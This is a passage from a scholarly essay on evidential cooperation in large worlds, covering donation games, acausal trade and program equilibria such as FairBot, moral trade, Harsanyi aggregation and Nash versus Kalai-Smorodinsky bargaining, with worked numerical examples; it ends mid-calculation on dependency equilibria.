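If our decisions correlate with those of distant agents who want different things, we have a reason to help agents who will never find out and who may have no way to help us. When people cooperate, they usually help those who have helped them or might do so later.

### No need for reciprocity

Two neighbours who take turns minding each other's children rely on reciprocity. Each can stop if the other doesn't do her share, which works only because they deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the other does. Oesterheld uses two variants of the donation game to show that ECL needs neither repeated interaction nor observation.

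In the donation circle, six players form a ring. Each can either give $5 to the next player or keep $2 for herself, and they all choose once, without communicating. No player can give to the person who can give to her. If they played many rounds and each saw what the player before her had done, a gift could eventually come back to the giver, because each player could respond to a gift by giving to the next player. But all five of the others would have to respond this way.

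An evidential decision theorist only has to consider the player before her, because nobody else can give her money. As with any single partner, she cooperates if the correlation between their decisions is above the cost divided by the benefit, which here is 2/5. This threshold doesn't depend on the number of players.

The donation ladder is a long line instead of a ring. Each player can again give $5 to the next player or keep $2, but nobody knows her own place in the line. Reciprocity cannot work here even over many rounds, because nothing a player does ever affects anyone before her. She can still have an evidential reason to cooperate. In a line of 100 players, she has a 99% chance of having someone before her, so she should cooperate if the correlation is above 2/(0.99 × 5), or about 0.404. (The argument is harder to make if players know their places, as a later section explains.)

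Differences in power can create ladders like this. Oesterheld imagines a civilisation that could safely destroy a much more primitive one for its resources. If it spares the weaker civilisation, it gains evidence that civilisations stronger than itself will spare it.

Differences in values can do the same. In another of Oesterheld's examples, Luca cares only about conscious experience and believes that no computation could be conscious. He therefore doesn't care what happens in universes that a computer could simulate, but their inhabitants probably care about what happens in his. Luca can help them using few resources, though they can't help him in return. Oesterheld thinks Luca should help them, because this makes it more likely that other agents, including some he cannot help, will promote his goals.

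Pretending to cooperate therefore gains nothing in ECL. In ordinary cooperation, the reward depends on what others see, so a convincing pretence can be rewarded as much as real help, and help that nobody notices goes unrewarded. In ECL, nobody sees what anyone else does. If a player in the donation circle praises generosity but keeps her $2, she should expect the player before her to do the same. Likewise, if we help distant agents only half-heartedly, that is evidence that they will help us only half-heartedly.

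### Whom can cooperators leave out?

Oesterheld answers that we can safely exclude only agents who don't cooperate on these grounds at all. If we exclude them, we should expect other cooperators to do so too, but this doesn't hurt us because we are not among those excluded. A commenter on *Acausal normalcy*, a forum post about norms that agents without contact might share, similarly says that people who try to exploit ECL automatically drop out of it. We cannot identify individual agents at such distances, so in practice we exclude non-cooperators by giving no weight to values that only they hold.

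A narrower rule is risky because it may exclude us when others adopt it. Suppose the players in the donation circle decide to help only those who can help them. No two players can help each other, so each keeps $2 instead of getting $5. Similarly, a civilisation that refuses to help weaker ones should expect stronger ones to refuse to help it.

This argument doesn't work for a civilisation that knows it is the most powerful, since it has nothing to fear from such a rule. Oesterheld suggests that civilisations might conceal their strength partly because cooperation is easier to maintain if nobody knows who is strongest. The argument also doesn't seem to rule out excluding agents who can't help anyone, since any agent who knows she has some power could exclude them without risking her own exclusion. So the argument may allow one more exclusion than Oesterheld does, at least among agents who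 already know their own position.

The rule is also less clear-cut than it sounds, because correlations vary in strength. Two AI systems built on the same decision theory may correlate more strongly than two humans, and the stronger the correlation, the smaller the benefit needed to justify cooperating. Oesterheld leaves open whether cooperators would therefore form clusters. Treutlein thinks a subgroup would plausibly make its own compromise if all its members gained by it. The risk of exclusion by everyone else would deter them only if they would lose more from it than they gained by leaving. Whether this is true of any group depends on the terms of the wider compromise.

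### Acausal trade

In acausal trade, agents who have no contact predict each other's behaviour and make their own depend on it. According to *Acausal trade*, a reference page on LessWrong, they need not be similar or even know that the other exists, as long as each can estimate how likely such a partner is and what it would do. An agent who plans to back out at the last moment gains nothing, because a good enough predictor will foresee this. According to the same page, the weaker side must also be able to do something worthwhile for the stronger. ECL does not require the weaker side to be able to do this, as the donation ladder shows.

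The main technical difficulty is an infinite regress. Suppose Alice will cooperate only if she predicts that Bob will, and Bob has the same policy. To predict Bob's choice, Alice has to work out what he predicts about her, which depends on what she predicts about him, and so on. If each fully simulated the other, every simulation would have to contain another one, and neither Alice nor Bob would ever finish.

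Computer programs that can read each other's code can avoid mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma in several ways. The simplest is to cooperate only with exact copies, but then two programs that differ by a single character will defect against each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a more flexible program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it and cooperates only if it finds one.

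One might expect two FairBots to wait for each other forever, but they cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If it were provable, each program could find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and the statement would be true.
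3. The system can prove step 2, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement.
4. Given enough time, both programs find the proof they need and cooperate.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone, although they would still cooperate if it defected. Barasz and colleagues therefore propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but not with unconditional cooperators. Oesterheld's exclusion rule similarly leaves out agents who would help whatever others did, since their cooperation doesn't depend on a link between decisions.

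Proofs are hard to find for programs as opaque as large neural networks. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) builds on an earlier program of Oesterheld's that uses simulation instead. With a small probability, say 5%, the program cooperates. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent and copies what the simulated opponent does. Two such programs may simulate each other many levels deep, but each level has a 5% chance of being the last, so there are 19 simulations on average. The innermost program cooperates, and all the others copy it.

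With three players, each simulation can start two more, so the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program first draw a random number of steps and then run the others as if they were at earlier steps. The number of steps left keeps falling, so the simulations must stop.

ECL avoids most of this machinery because it relies on similarity, and participants don't need to check whether anyone else cooperated. Treutlein thinks humans might be capable of ECL, whereas acausal trade is probably feasible only for superhuman AI.

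Acausal trade also leaves more room for coercion than ECL does. If an agent acts on predictions about others, those others may try to exploit this by committing to a threat that the agent will foresee. Whoever commits first may get better terms, so each side has a reason to commit early, perhaps before thinking carefully. In the simplest form of ECL, agents don't respond to predictions about each other, so there is nobody to threaten. Treutlein says coercion should therefore be irrelevant to ECL, but allows that threats might still affect what happens if the agents reach no compromise.

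### Is there really a line between them?

Oesterheld treats superrationality as a special case of acausal trade in which agents don't need to model each other because they know they are similar. Treutlein goes further and sees "no principled distinction" between ECL and acausal trade. To estimate P(C|C), the probability that another agent cooperates given that we do, we have to work out what a similar but not identical mind would do in a similar but not identical situation, while that mind is trying to work out the same thing about us. We already have to make choices while forming these conditional beliefs, so we can't settle the beliefs first and then choose the best act.

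Language models have a version of this problem. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Google's small Gemma 3 model and Claude Haiku 4.5 each gave conflicting answers at the same level of similarity. When Gemma defected, it first concluded that defecting was the dominant choice and then inferred that a similar player would conclude the same. Its inference from similarity therefore depended on the conclusion it had already reached.

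If Treutlein is right, the decision correlation may depend on our own commitments about how to respond to others, so we can't treat it as a fixed number. This would bring back some of the problems of bargaining, threats and early commitment, and it would make ECL look harder for humans. Treutlein quotes Max Daniel, who read a draft and connected this point with doubts about whether ECL has practical implications for people.

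The regress matters less when the agents are more alike. A player facing an exact copy doesn't need to model it, while two agents with nothing in common can rely only on models of each other. ECL falls between these cases because it needs agents who reason alike but want different things. Treutlein thinks people should still form the best conditional beliefs they can, using both what they know about similar agents and what such agents would agree to if they could bargain. That seems reasonable, but it makes the small correlations in the earlier calculations partly guesses about an unsolved problem.

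### Moral trade, moral uncertainty and preference utilitarianism

People can also have reasons unrelated to correlated decisions for promoting values they don't hold. They may make a deal with someone who has different moral views, hedge because they are unsure which moral view is correct, or accept preference utilitarianism, the view that morality consists in satisfying everyone's preferences.

| | Whose values count? | How much? | Why? |
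|---|---|---|---|
| ECL | Those of agents who cooperate on the same grounds | As a common compromise determines, usually more for those with more power | Helping them is evidence that others will help us |
| Moral trade | Those of the other party | As much as the parties negotiate | The other party does something in return |
| Moral uncertainty | Those of any moral view that might be correct | More for views that seem more likely | The view may be true |
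| Preference utilitarianism | Those of everyone with preferences | Usually equally for equally strong preferences | Satisfying preferences is what matters morally |

Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his main example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul about global poverty. She agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if he becomes a vegetarian, and both think the world is better for it. Even direct opponents can trade. If Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity, they may both prefer to give the combined $2,000 to Oxfam instead.

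Such deals require two kinds of trust. Victoria has to trust that Paul is avoiding meat and that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. Ord calls the second kind "counterfactual trust" and thinks it is particularly hard to establish. ECL doesn't require the first kind because there is no deal to break, but it has its own version of the second. If distant agents would have helped anyway, we gain nothing by cooperating. We also can't ask them what they would have done, as Victoria can ask Paul.

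Ord also points out that under most forms of consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, someone should break a deal if nobody could enforce it and her reputation wouldn't suffer. But a consequentialist who follows EDT may have a reason to keep it, because breaking it would be evidence that similar agents break theirs.

Hedging between moral views resembles moral trade in that both look for options that do well by several sets of values. But as Ord notes, trade has a default option, which is what would happen without a deal, and moral uncertainty has no equivalent. A trader won't accept a deal she thinks is worse than no deal, whereas someone unsure between two moral views may choose an act that one of them ranks below what she would otherwise have done. ECL is closer to trade in this respect, since an agent has no reason to cooperate if she expects her values to do worse as a result.

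Moral uncertainty and ECL can still lead to similar conclusions. Oesterheld discusses a 2011 dissertation by Evan Williams on how to act without knowing which moral theory is correct. Williams defends democracy and liberty, partly because they help people who may have some access to the moral truth act on it. Oesterheld doubts that moral theories can be objectively true, but he also sees value in giving people more power to pursue their goals, mainly when distant cooperators are likely to share those goals.

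Preference utilitarianism is closer still, and Oesterheld calls the compromise he proposes "essentially a form" of it. But a preference utilitarian may have to count every creature with preferences, and very simple minds could be so numerous that they outweigh the others. In ECL, the preferences of creatures that can't reason about cooperation count only if cooperators care about them. Compromises also usually give people weight in proportion to their power, so a billionaire who cooperates for these reasons would count for far more than a beggar who does. Oesterheld says most people would find this unethical.

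Someone who became certain of her own moral view would stop hedging between moral theories, but ECL would give her as much reason as before to cooperate with distant agents who disagree with her. If she learned that no such agents existed, ECL would no longer give her a reason to help anyone, while a preference utilitarian who learned the same would still help people here.

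## What common goal should the cooperators adopt?

Premise 6 requires the cooperators to arrive at a common goal without negotiating. Oesterheld calls this goal a compromise utility function. Each cooperator then pursues it by whatever means she has.

Treutlein illustrates the problem with an example adapted from Stuart Armstrong. Alice has 10 units of a resource, and Bob, in another region, has 5. Each can divide their own units between Alice's values and Bob's. Alice gets 1 unit of utility for every unit that anyone spends on her values. Bob's values have diminishing returns within each region, where he gets √(2*x*) units of utility if someone spends *x* units on them.

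Without a deal, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. If each spends 1 unit on the other's values, Alice still gets 10, but Bob gets √2 from her region and √8 from his own, or about 4.24. He gains because the first unit in a new region is worth much more to him than the fifth unit in his own. Many other deals would benefit both of them, and they have to settle on one without talking.

### Why a weighted sum?

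Oesterheld starts from a weak condition. If every cooperator likes one prospect at least as much as another, the compromise must rank it at least as high. (A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities.) By a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, any compromise utility function that meets this condition is equivalent to a weighted sum of the cooperators' own utility functions:

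λ₁*u*₁ + λ₂*u*₂ + … + λₙ*u*ₙ

None of the weights, the λ's, has to be negative. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, the compromise must be indifferent too. Its value for a prospect therefore depends only on how much utility each cooperator gets.
2. The cooperators and the compromise all value a gamble at the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. If a gamble is halfway between two outcomes for every cooperator, it must be halfway between them for the compromise.
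3. Only a weighted sum, plus a constant that affects no decision, always turns averages into averages in this way.

The theorem excludes some attractive rules. One such rule scores each outcome by the utility of the worst-off agent. Suppose two agents can have 0.4 each or toss a coin that gives one 1 and the other 0. Both prefer the coin toss, which gives each an expected utility of 0.5. But someone gets 0 however the coin lands, so the coin toss scores 0 and the rule selects 0.4 each.

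Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) explains, but several later authors have given correct proofs. According to *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), even a rule that slightly violates the unanimity condition is still close to a weighted sum.

However, the theorem does not determine the weights. It even allows an agent to give all the weight to her own utility function.

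### Why the same weights for everyone?

If the cooperators use different weights, they miss some of the possible gains from cooperation. Suppose Alice's utility has a weight of 1 and Bob's has a weight of *w*. An agent who maximises the weighted sum spends on Bob's values until another unit would add no more there than it would if spent on Alice's. If *x* is the amount spent on Bob's values, this happens when √(2*x*) = *w*, so the agent spends *w*²/2 on them.

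Suppose Alice sets *w* at 1.5 and Bob sets it at 2.5, so each favours their own values. Alice spends 1.125 units on Bob's values and Bob spends 3.125. Alice ends up with 10.75 and Bob with 4. If both had set *w* at 2, each would have spent 2 units on Bob's values. Bob would still have had 4, but Alice would have had 11, so their disagreement makes her worse off without helping him.

Treutlein proves a general version for value systems to which each region contributes independently. If everyone uses the same positive weights, no other outcome would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. If the weights differ and each agent's options vary smoothly, there is always an outcome that would. The weights set the rate at which an agent will give up one value system's utility for another's. If two agents use different rates, each can shift a little effort towards the value system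 she has a comparative advantage in serving, and both value systems gain.

Whether small differences in weights do harm depends on how smoothly an agent's options vary. If an agent has only a few distinct options, the same one may be best under a range of weights, and small differences within that range do no harm.

### Is it self-defeating to favour one's own values?

Oesterheld argues that cooperators should not give their own values extra weight. Suppose two agents in symmetrical positions each choose between 100 units of utility for themselves and 105 for the other. If both give, both get 105. But if each counts her own utility at 110% of its value, her own 100 units count as 110, so both keep them and miss the extra 5. They would then have reason to trade again until their weights were equal. Oesterheld is "moderately confident" that every biased compromise misses gains in this way,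 but has no formal proof.

Treutlein's theorem gives cooperators a reason not to favour their own values in the cases it covers. Two agents who each favour their own values are using different weights, which the theorem shows is wasteful for the group. It does not show that an individual would do better by giving up this bias. She would only if her doing so were strong enough evidence that the others will too.

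When correlations are imperfect, some bias toward one's own values can be rational. In Finnveden's paperclip and staple example, the correlations are 0.2 within each group and 0.1 between the groups. Suppose the two groups are equally large and everyone can either keep 100 for their own values or give 105 to the other group's. An agent who gives should expect her values to lose 0.2 × 100 = 20 for each member of her group and gain 0.1 × 105 = 10.5 for each member of the other group, so she should keep the 100. With these correlations, she should help only when the benefit is more than twice the cost, even though everyone would be better off if they all helped whenever the benefit exceeded the cost.

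So favouring our own values is self-defeating only if our decisions are as strongly linked to those of agents with other values as to those of agents who share ours. If DiGiovanni is right that the links between agents who share values are much stronger, a large bias towards our own values could be rational. Nguyen and Aldred suggest a simple policy of helping other cooperators' values whenever we can do so more efficiently than we can help our own. On the figures above, we would have to be more than twice as efficient at helping their values as at helping ours.

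This is still compatible with common weights if the cooperators add up expected utilities, each based on that agent's own beliefs. In one of Treutlein's models, there are two types of agent, and each thinks that three quarters of the others are of its own type. Both types maximise the same sum of expected utilities, yet only a tenth of the expected utility that each produces goes to the other type. Uncertainty about what others want has a similar effect, since a value system can have a high weight but little influence on what we do if we don't know how to help it.

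### Why can't we just add up the utilities?

The obvious way to be impartial is to give every utility function the same weight, which Harsanyi defended by imagining that we choose before knowing who we will be. But utility functions have no common unit. They represent how an agent ranks prospects, so multiplying all her numbers by 100 leaves her ranking and her choices unchanged, but makes her count for 100 times as much in a sum.

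If we add up Alice's and Bob's utilities as they stand, *w* is 1. Each devotes half a unit to Bob's values, so Alice gets 14 and Bob gets 2. If we triple Bob's numbers, which doesn't change what he wants, *w* is 3. Each then devotes 4.5 units to Bob's values, and both get 6 in the original units. Each of these compromises leaves one of them worse off than no deal.

Scott Garrabrant (2022), in *Let's pretend that you are a utilitarian*, imagines a Cookie Monster who gets a "bazillion" units of utility from every cookie. Anyone who maximised total utility would spend nearly everything on cookies. Someone who instead helped whoever was worst off would spend nearly everything on Oscar the Grouch, whose utility never rises above a bazillionth of a unit. We can make almost anyone resemble either character by choosing the scale on which we measure their utility.

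### Putting utilities on the same scale

Range normalisation sets each agent's worst possible outcome at 0 and her best at 1. Alice's utility can range from 0 to 15 and Bob's from 0 to about 7.63, so *w* is about 1.96. Alice then gets 11.14 and Bob gets 3.93, which is good for both.

Giving everyone's preferences equal weight works less well when resources are very unequal. Oesterheld imagines a compromise between a millionaire and a beggar who want different things. With equal weights, the millionaire spends half her resources on the beggar's goals and gets almost nothing in return.

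Equal resources don't solve the problem. Suppose one agent cares almost entirely about something that is rarely attainable. Another divides all outcomes into good and bad, and most decisions affect which kind she gets. A typical decision might be worth 0.001 to him and 0.3 to her on the normalised scale, so the compromise would serve her nearly all the time and he would have little reason to join. If she accepts range normalisation because she knows that it favours her, her decision is little evidence of what people in his position will decide. Range normalisation also can't handle agents who want more of something without limit, because such an agent has no best outcome to set at 1.

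Variance normalisation rescales utilities so that they all have the same variance across the possible outcomes. Oesterheld considers this promising, and cites a proof by Owen Cotton-Barratt that, under certain assumptions, only this method gives everyone equal voting power. Treutlein objects that it can leave someone worse off than they would be with no deal, and that a rational agent who expected this would not take part. In his example, the compromise raises one player's utility from 0 to 3 but lowers the other's from 0 to −1.

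The objection also applies to Alice and Bob, who can both gain from a deal. A defender therefore can't answer it just by replying that the losing player in the previous example already had her best possible outcome, so no deal could have benefited her and she had no reason to be included. If every way of dividing each budget is equally likely, the standard deviation of Alice's utility is 2.5 times that of Bob's, so variance normalisation sets *w* at 2.5. Alice and Bob then each spend 3.125 units on Bob's values. Bob gets 5, while Alice gets 8.75, less than the 10 she would have had on her own.

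Oesterheld prefers a different test of neutrality, under which everyone should expect the same gain from the compromise. Comparing gains still requires a common scale, but a mistake about the scale does less damage, because everyone gains something. He leaves several details open, such as what baseline to measure the gains against. He also thinks that a value system's gain should probably be proportional to the resources its holders contribute. Otherwise, an agent whose values many others already represent might gain nothing by joining.

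### The Nash bargaining solution

Treutlein proposes choosing the outcome directly and working out the weights afterwards. He favours the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of everyone's gains over the outcome without a deal. The units of utility don't matter, because multiplying someone's utility by 100 makes every possible product 100 times larger, so the same outcome still comes first. The next section discusses what the outcome without a deal should be.

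Alice and Bob should each spend the same amount, *x*, on Bob's values, because any efficient deal uses a common weight. Alice then gets 15 − 2*x* and Bob gets 2√(2*x*), so the product of their gains is

(5 − 2*x*) × (2√(2*x*) − √10)

Writing *s* for √(2*x*) and setting the derivative to zero gives 3*s*² − √10 × *s* − 5 = 0. The positive solution is *s* ≈ 1.92, so *x* ≈ 1.85. Alice spends 8.15 units on her own values and Bob spends 3.15 on hers, which gives her 11.31. Bob gets 3.84.

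The main alternative is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives everyone the same fraction of their greatest possible gain. Alice would gain 5 if both agents spent everything on her values, and Bob would gain 4.47 if they spent everything on his. The solution has each agent spend about 2.02 units on Bob's values, which gives each of them about 19% of their maximum.

| Method | Weight on Bob's utility | Alice gets | Bob gets |
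|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | – | 10 | 3.16 |
| Unscaled sum | 1 | 14 | 2 |
| Range normalisation | 1.96 | 11.14 | 3.93 |
| Variance normalisation | 2.5 | 8.75 | 5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 2.01 | 10.96 | 4.02 |
| Nash | 1.92 | 11.31 | 3.84 |

Supporters of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution consider it fairer because someone with better possibilities gets more. Treutlein rejects this view of fairness and thinks the solution goes wrong when several agents share the same values. Suppose three players have 1 unit of extra utility to divide, and two of them want the same thing, so whatever one gets, the other gets too. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives half a unit to the shared goal and half to the third player's goal. The Nash solution counts the shared gain twice in the product, so it gives two thirds to the shared goal and one third to the other, as if each player had contributed an equal share.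 For cooperation among many types of agent, he similarly suggests raising each type's gain to the power of that type's prior probability, so that common types count for more.

The Nash solution is also closer to Oesterheld's proposal than it may seem. Rachmilevitch (2023), in *The Nash bargaining solution*, cites a result by Lloyd Shapley from 1969. Among solutions that don't depend on the units, only Nash's both maximises the sum of utilities and equalises them under some common scaling. Garrabrant sketches a proof that such a scaling exists:

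1. Take the outcome with the largest product of gains, and rescale everyone's utility so that each gain is exactly 1.
2. Suppose that some other outcome had a larger total gain on this scale. A gamble that gave this outcome a small probability would raise the total slightly.
3. When all the gains are 1, a small change in their product is almost exactly equal to the change in their total. The gamble would therefore have a larger product too, which contradicts step 1.
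4. So no outcome has a larger total, and everyone gains the same amount.

For Alice and Bob, the scaling multiplies Bob's utility by 1.92, so his gain of 0.68 becomes 1.31, the same as Alice's. If Oesterheld's cooperators gave everyone equal gains on this scale, they would choose the Nash solution.

### Would distant agents choose the same method?

Nobody bargains in ECL, so a method is useful only if agents who can't communicate would independently settle on it. Game theorists call such a natural choice a Schelling point. Treutlein thinks the Nash solution is a good candidate because it follows from simple requirements. One of them is that if we fix some players' shares and let the rest divide what remains by the same method, nobody's share changes. Models in which players take turns making offers also lead to the Nash solution as the risk of talks breaking down between offers approaches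 zero. His Google Scholar search also found more than ten times as many papers on Nash's solution as on Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

The number of papers on a bargaining solution is weak evidence about what aliens would choose, since, as Treutlein admits, Nash is famous and published first. Human researchers haven't settled on one method. *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026), which studies how two travellers could save time by helping each other, compares four, including the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. According to *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, these two solutions give the same result if the parties have enough of a shared currency to compensate each other for any change, but agents in separate regions have no such currency.

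Still, exact agreement may not be necessary. Suppose Alice follows the Nash solution and Bob follows the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Alice gets about 11.13 and Bob about 3.93, so both do well. A common weight that gave Bob the same amount would give Alice only about 0.002 more. Larger disagreements are more harmful. If Bob used variance normalisation instead, Alice would get 10.03, which is hardly better than no deal. Premise 6 therefore requires only that the cooperators' weights be close.

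Oesterheld doubts a formal solution would be enough in practice, since we can't write down our own utility functions, let alone those of distant agents. He suggests ordinary intuitions about fairness, which serve people well in most negotiations, might secure many of the benefits.

### When one agent's best act depends on another's

So far, each agent has been able to pursue the compromise without knowing what anyone else is doing. This is possible because of additive separability, the assumption that regions contribute independently. If *u*ᵢⱼ(*a*ⱼ) is what agent *j*'s act contributes to agent *i*'s values, the compromise is

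Σᵢ λᵢ Σⱼ *u*ᵢⱼ(*a*ⱼ) = Σⱼ [Σᵢ λᵢ *u*ᵢⱼ(*a*ⱼ)]

Changing the order of the sums groups everything that depends on agent *j*'s act into one term. She only has to make that term as large as possible.

Even then, maximizing the weighted sum may not pick out a deal that benefits everyone. Oesterheld describes three players with different tastes in cake, whose enjoyment rises steadily with the amount they eat. They can redistribute their strawberry and vanilla cake so that all three are better off. But under almost any weights, the sum is largest when one player gets all the strawberry and one gets all the vanilla, so somebody gets nothing. The only exceptions are weights that produce an exact tie, in which case the sum doesn't determine who should get the cake.

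Choosing an outcome directly doesn't always help, because there may be several ways to reach it. In Treutlein's example, two agents aim for 1 unit each. The first contributes 2 units to herself and −1 to the second, while the second contributes half a unit to each. Either plan would work with a suitable partner, but together they give the first agent 2.5 units and the second −0.5. Treutlein expects such ties to be rare in practice, since returns usually diminish.

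The difficulty is more serious when values aren't additively separable. Suppose someone values the existence of a proof of some theorem somewhere, but not of further proofs. Whether a civilisation should look for one then depends on whether another civilisation already has it. Concern for biodiversity may not be separable either. Oesterheld warns that people whose own values are separable can't simply leave such value systems out of the compromise, because doing so would be evidence that others leave theirs out too.

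He illustrates the problem with "Platonia five", adapted from a dilemma of Hofstadter's. A trillionaire writes to 20 people who reason alike. If exactly five of them reply, those five get $1 billion each, and otherwise nobody gets anything. The players can't communicate or share the money afterwards. They can easily agree on the goal of exactly five replies, but none of them can work out from that goal whether to reply. If they all reach the same definite answer, either 20 people reply or none do.

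The best they can do is to reply at random, each with the same probability *p*. The chance that exactly five reply is

15,504 × *p*⁵ × (1 − *p*)¹⁵

where 15,504 is the number of ways to choose five people from 20. This is largest when 5/*p* = 15/(1 − *p*), so *p* = 1/4. The group then has about a 20.2% chance of winning, and each player has about a 5.1% chance of getting $1 billion.

The players could do much better if each letter also had a number from 1 to 20 on the back. Before turning the letters over, each player could resolve to reply only if her number was between 1 and 5. The group would be certain to win if everyone chose the same five numbers, and these are the ones that others are most likely to think of. Distant civilisations have no such numbering and no shared customs to take its place.

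Random choice is less wasteful when a few extra attempts do little harm. Suppose 1,000 civilisations could each prove the theorem by giving up 1 unit of value, and the first proof is worth 500 units to the compromise. If all of them try, they lose 500 units on net, and if none do, they gain nothing. If each tries with a probability of about 0.6%, about six try on average, and the chance that at least one does is about 99.8%. The expected net gain is about 493 units, compared with 499 if they could appoint a single civilisation.

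## How large are the gains, and would the compromise hold?

According to premise 5, agents can often help one another at little loss to themselves. This was assumed in the earlier examples, but it isn't always true. Oesterheld imagines a queen who wants as many paperclips as possible and a king in another universe who wants as many staples as possible. They reason in the same way, and each has a hundred tons of steel. If the queen turns ten tons into staples and the king turns ten tons into paperclips, there are still a hundred tons of each in total, the same as if neither had helped the other. They gain nothing by cooperating, however strongly their decisions correlate.

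### Where gains come from

The simplest source of gains is diminishing returns. Suppose that the utility an agent produces for a value system in her region is the square root of what she spends on it there. If she moves 1% of her budget from her own values to another value system, she produces only 0.5% less for her own, and the other gets 10% of what her whole budget could have given it. More generally, Treutlein argues that an agent already doing the best she can for her own values loses almost nothing by a small first shift, as long as her options vary smoothly. But her losses may then grow so quickly that hardly any further help is worthwhile.

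Comparative advantage is another source of gains. If the queen's factories made twice as many staples as paperclips from a ton of steel, and the king's made twice as many paperclips as staples, the rulers could each get twice as much of what they want by producing for each other. Some goals, unlike the rulers', can also be achieved together. People in the same society can be both happy and virtuous, so one project may serve two value systems.

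Increasing returns have the opposite effect. In Oesterheld's second version of the story, the rulers become more efficient the more they make of one product. If output is the square of the steel used, a hundred tons make 10,000 paperclips, while fifty tons make only 2,500. Together, the rulers make 5,000 paperclips and 5,000 staples if both split their steel evenly, but 10,000 of each if each ruler makes only what they want. They do best by specialising, which they would have done without any compromise.

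Agents may also be best at serving their own values because they understand them better. Oesterheld doubts that this usually rules out gains, since money and political influence are useful for almost any goal. But some altruists may have nearly constant returns. Someone who values the second billion happy lives as much as the first has less to gain from spreading her efforts across regions than someone who mainly wants each region to contain some great art. These two could still trade with each other, as Alice and Bob did in the previous section, but two agents with constant returns need another source of gains.

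### When agents think the others are rare

The gains also depend on how common each agent thinks the other value systems are. In Treutlein's Bayesian model, an agent weights what each type produces for her values by the probability that another agent is of that type. With two types, she gives probability *p* to her own type and *q* = 1 − *p* to the other.

Treutlein compares two kinds of returns, assuming that the types are equally common and that each thinks the same of its own type. He uses the Nash bargaining solution as the compromise. With square-root returns and one unit of resources each, an agent expects *p* from each of the others without a deal and √(*p*² + *q*²) with one. With logarithmic returns, utility is the logarithm of the amount spent, so each doubling adds the same amount. His formulas give these gains over having no deal:

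| Belief in the other type (*q*) | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns, 100 units of resources | Logarithmic returns, a billion units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 0.6% | 3% | 9% |

With square-root returns, the gains are roughly proportional to the square of *q* when *q* is small. If the other type seems half as likely, an agent expects its help half as often, and that help is about half as large. Stuart Armstrong called this the "double decrease".

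With logarithmic returns, the help an agent gives the other type hardly shrinks as that type becomes less likely. Suppose an agent has a billion units of resources and thinks there is a probability *q* of 1/10 that any other agent is of the other type. Under the compromise, she spends a tenth of her resources on that type's values. This reduces what she produces for her own values by about 0.5%, but she still achieves 89% of what she could have achieved for the other type's values with all her resources. The gains therefore fall roughly in proportion to *q*.

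Treutlein calls this the "Paretotopia" model, after an argument about conflict on Earth. Drexler (2018), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, asked what would happen if humanity suddenly had a thousand times its present resources. A later article, also titled *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, compares this with an increase of only 50%. Suppose two parties start with equal shares and have logarithmic utility. After a 50% increase, a party that takes 90% of the total gains about two and a half times as much utility as it would from an equal split, and the other party ends up worse off than before. After a thousandfold increase, a party that takes 90% gains less than a tenth more utility than it would from an equal split, and the other party still gains about three quarters as much as it would from an equal split.

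If distant agents have returns like these, reaching some reasonable deal matters much more than their choice of bargaining method. But they would still be tempted to take more, because on a logarithmic scale, going from 50% to 90% of the total adds the same utility however large the total is. The article acknowledges this limitation and argues that, in practice, people care less about doubling an enormous windfall than about doubling what they have now.

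A rare type can still benefit from trade. In another of Treutlein's examples with square-root returns, everyone agrees that three quarters of agents belong to one type and one quarter to the other. The common type gains about 23% and the rare type about 55%. In the table, by contrast, the gains fall because the types disagree about how common each one is, and each gives a higher estimate of its own share than the other does.

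Weaker correlations between the types have the same effect. Suppose the two types are equally common, but the correlation between them is a tenth of the correlation within each. The gain is then about 0.5% with square-root returns and 8% with logarithmic returns and a billion units. So even if cooperation is worthwhile, the gains may be small.

These figures also depend on the assumption that all agents start with the same prior beliefs about types and know that they do. Treutlein considers this assumption unrealistic for ECL and says that dropping it might reduce the gains further or make the analysis fail.

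### Can cooperation be an equilibrium?

Even if everyone would gain from a compromise, an individual agent may still do better by ignoring it. Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only her own choice. If each region contributes independently, the only Nash equilibrium is for all agents to do what is best for their own values in their own regions. But this test holds everyone else's choices fixed, so it leaves out the evidence ECL relies on.

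In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn (2007) proposed a different test to make cooperation rational in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A dependency equilibrium is a set of beliefs about what all the players will do and how their choices are linked. Under these beliefs, any act a player might choose must be at least as good for her as the alternatives, given what each act implies about the others' choices.

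Treutlein extends the concept to players who are unsure of one another's types, and gives an example with two equally likely types. A cooperator produces 2 units for each type's values, while a defector produces 3 for her own type's values and none for the other's. Suppose there are two players, and the other player is certain to make the same choice as the first, whatever his type. The first player's expected payoffs are:

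- 2 + ½ × 2 + ½ × 2 = 4 if she cooperates;
- 3 + ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 4.5 if she defects.

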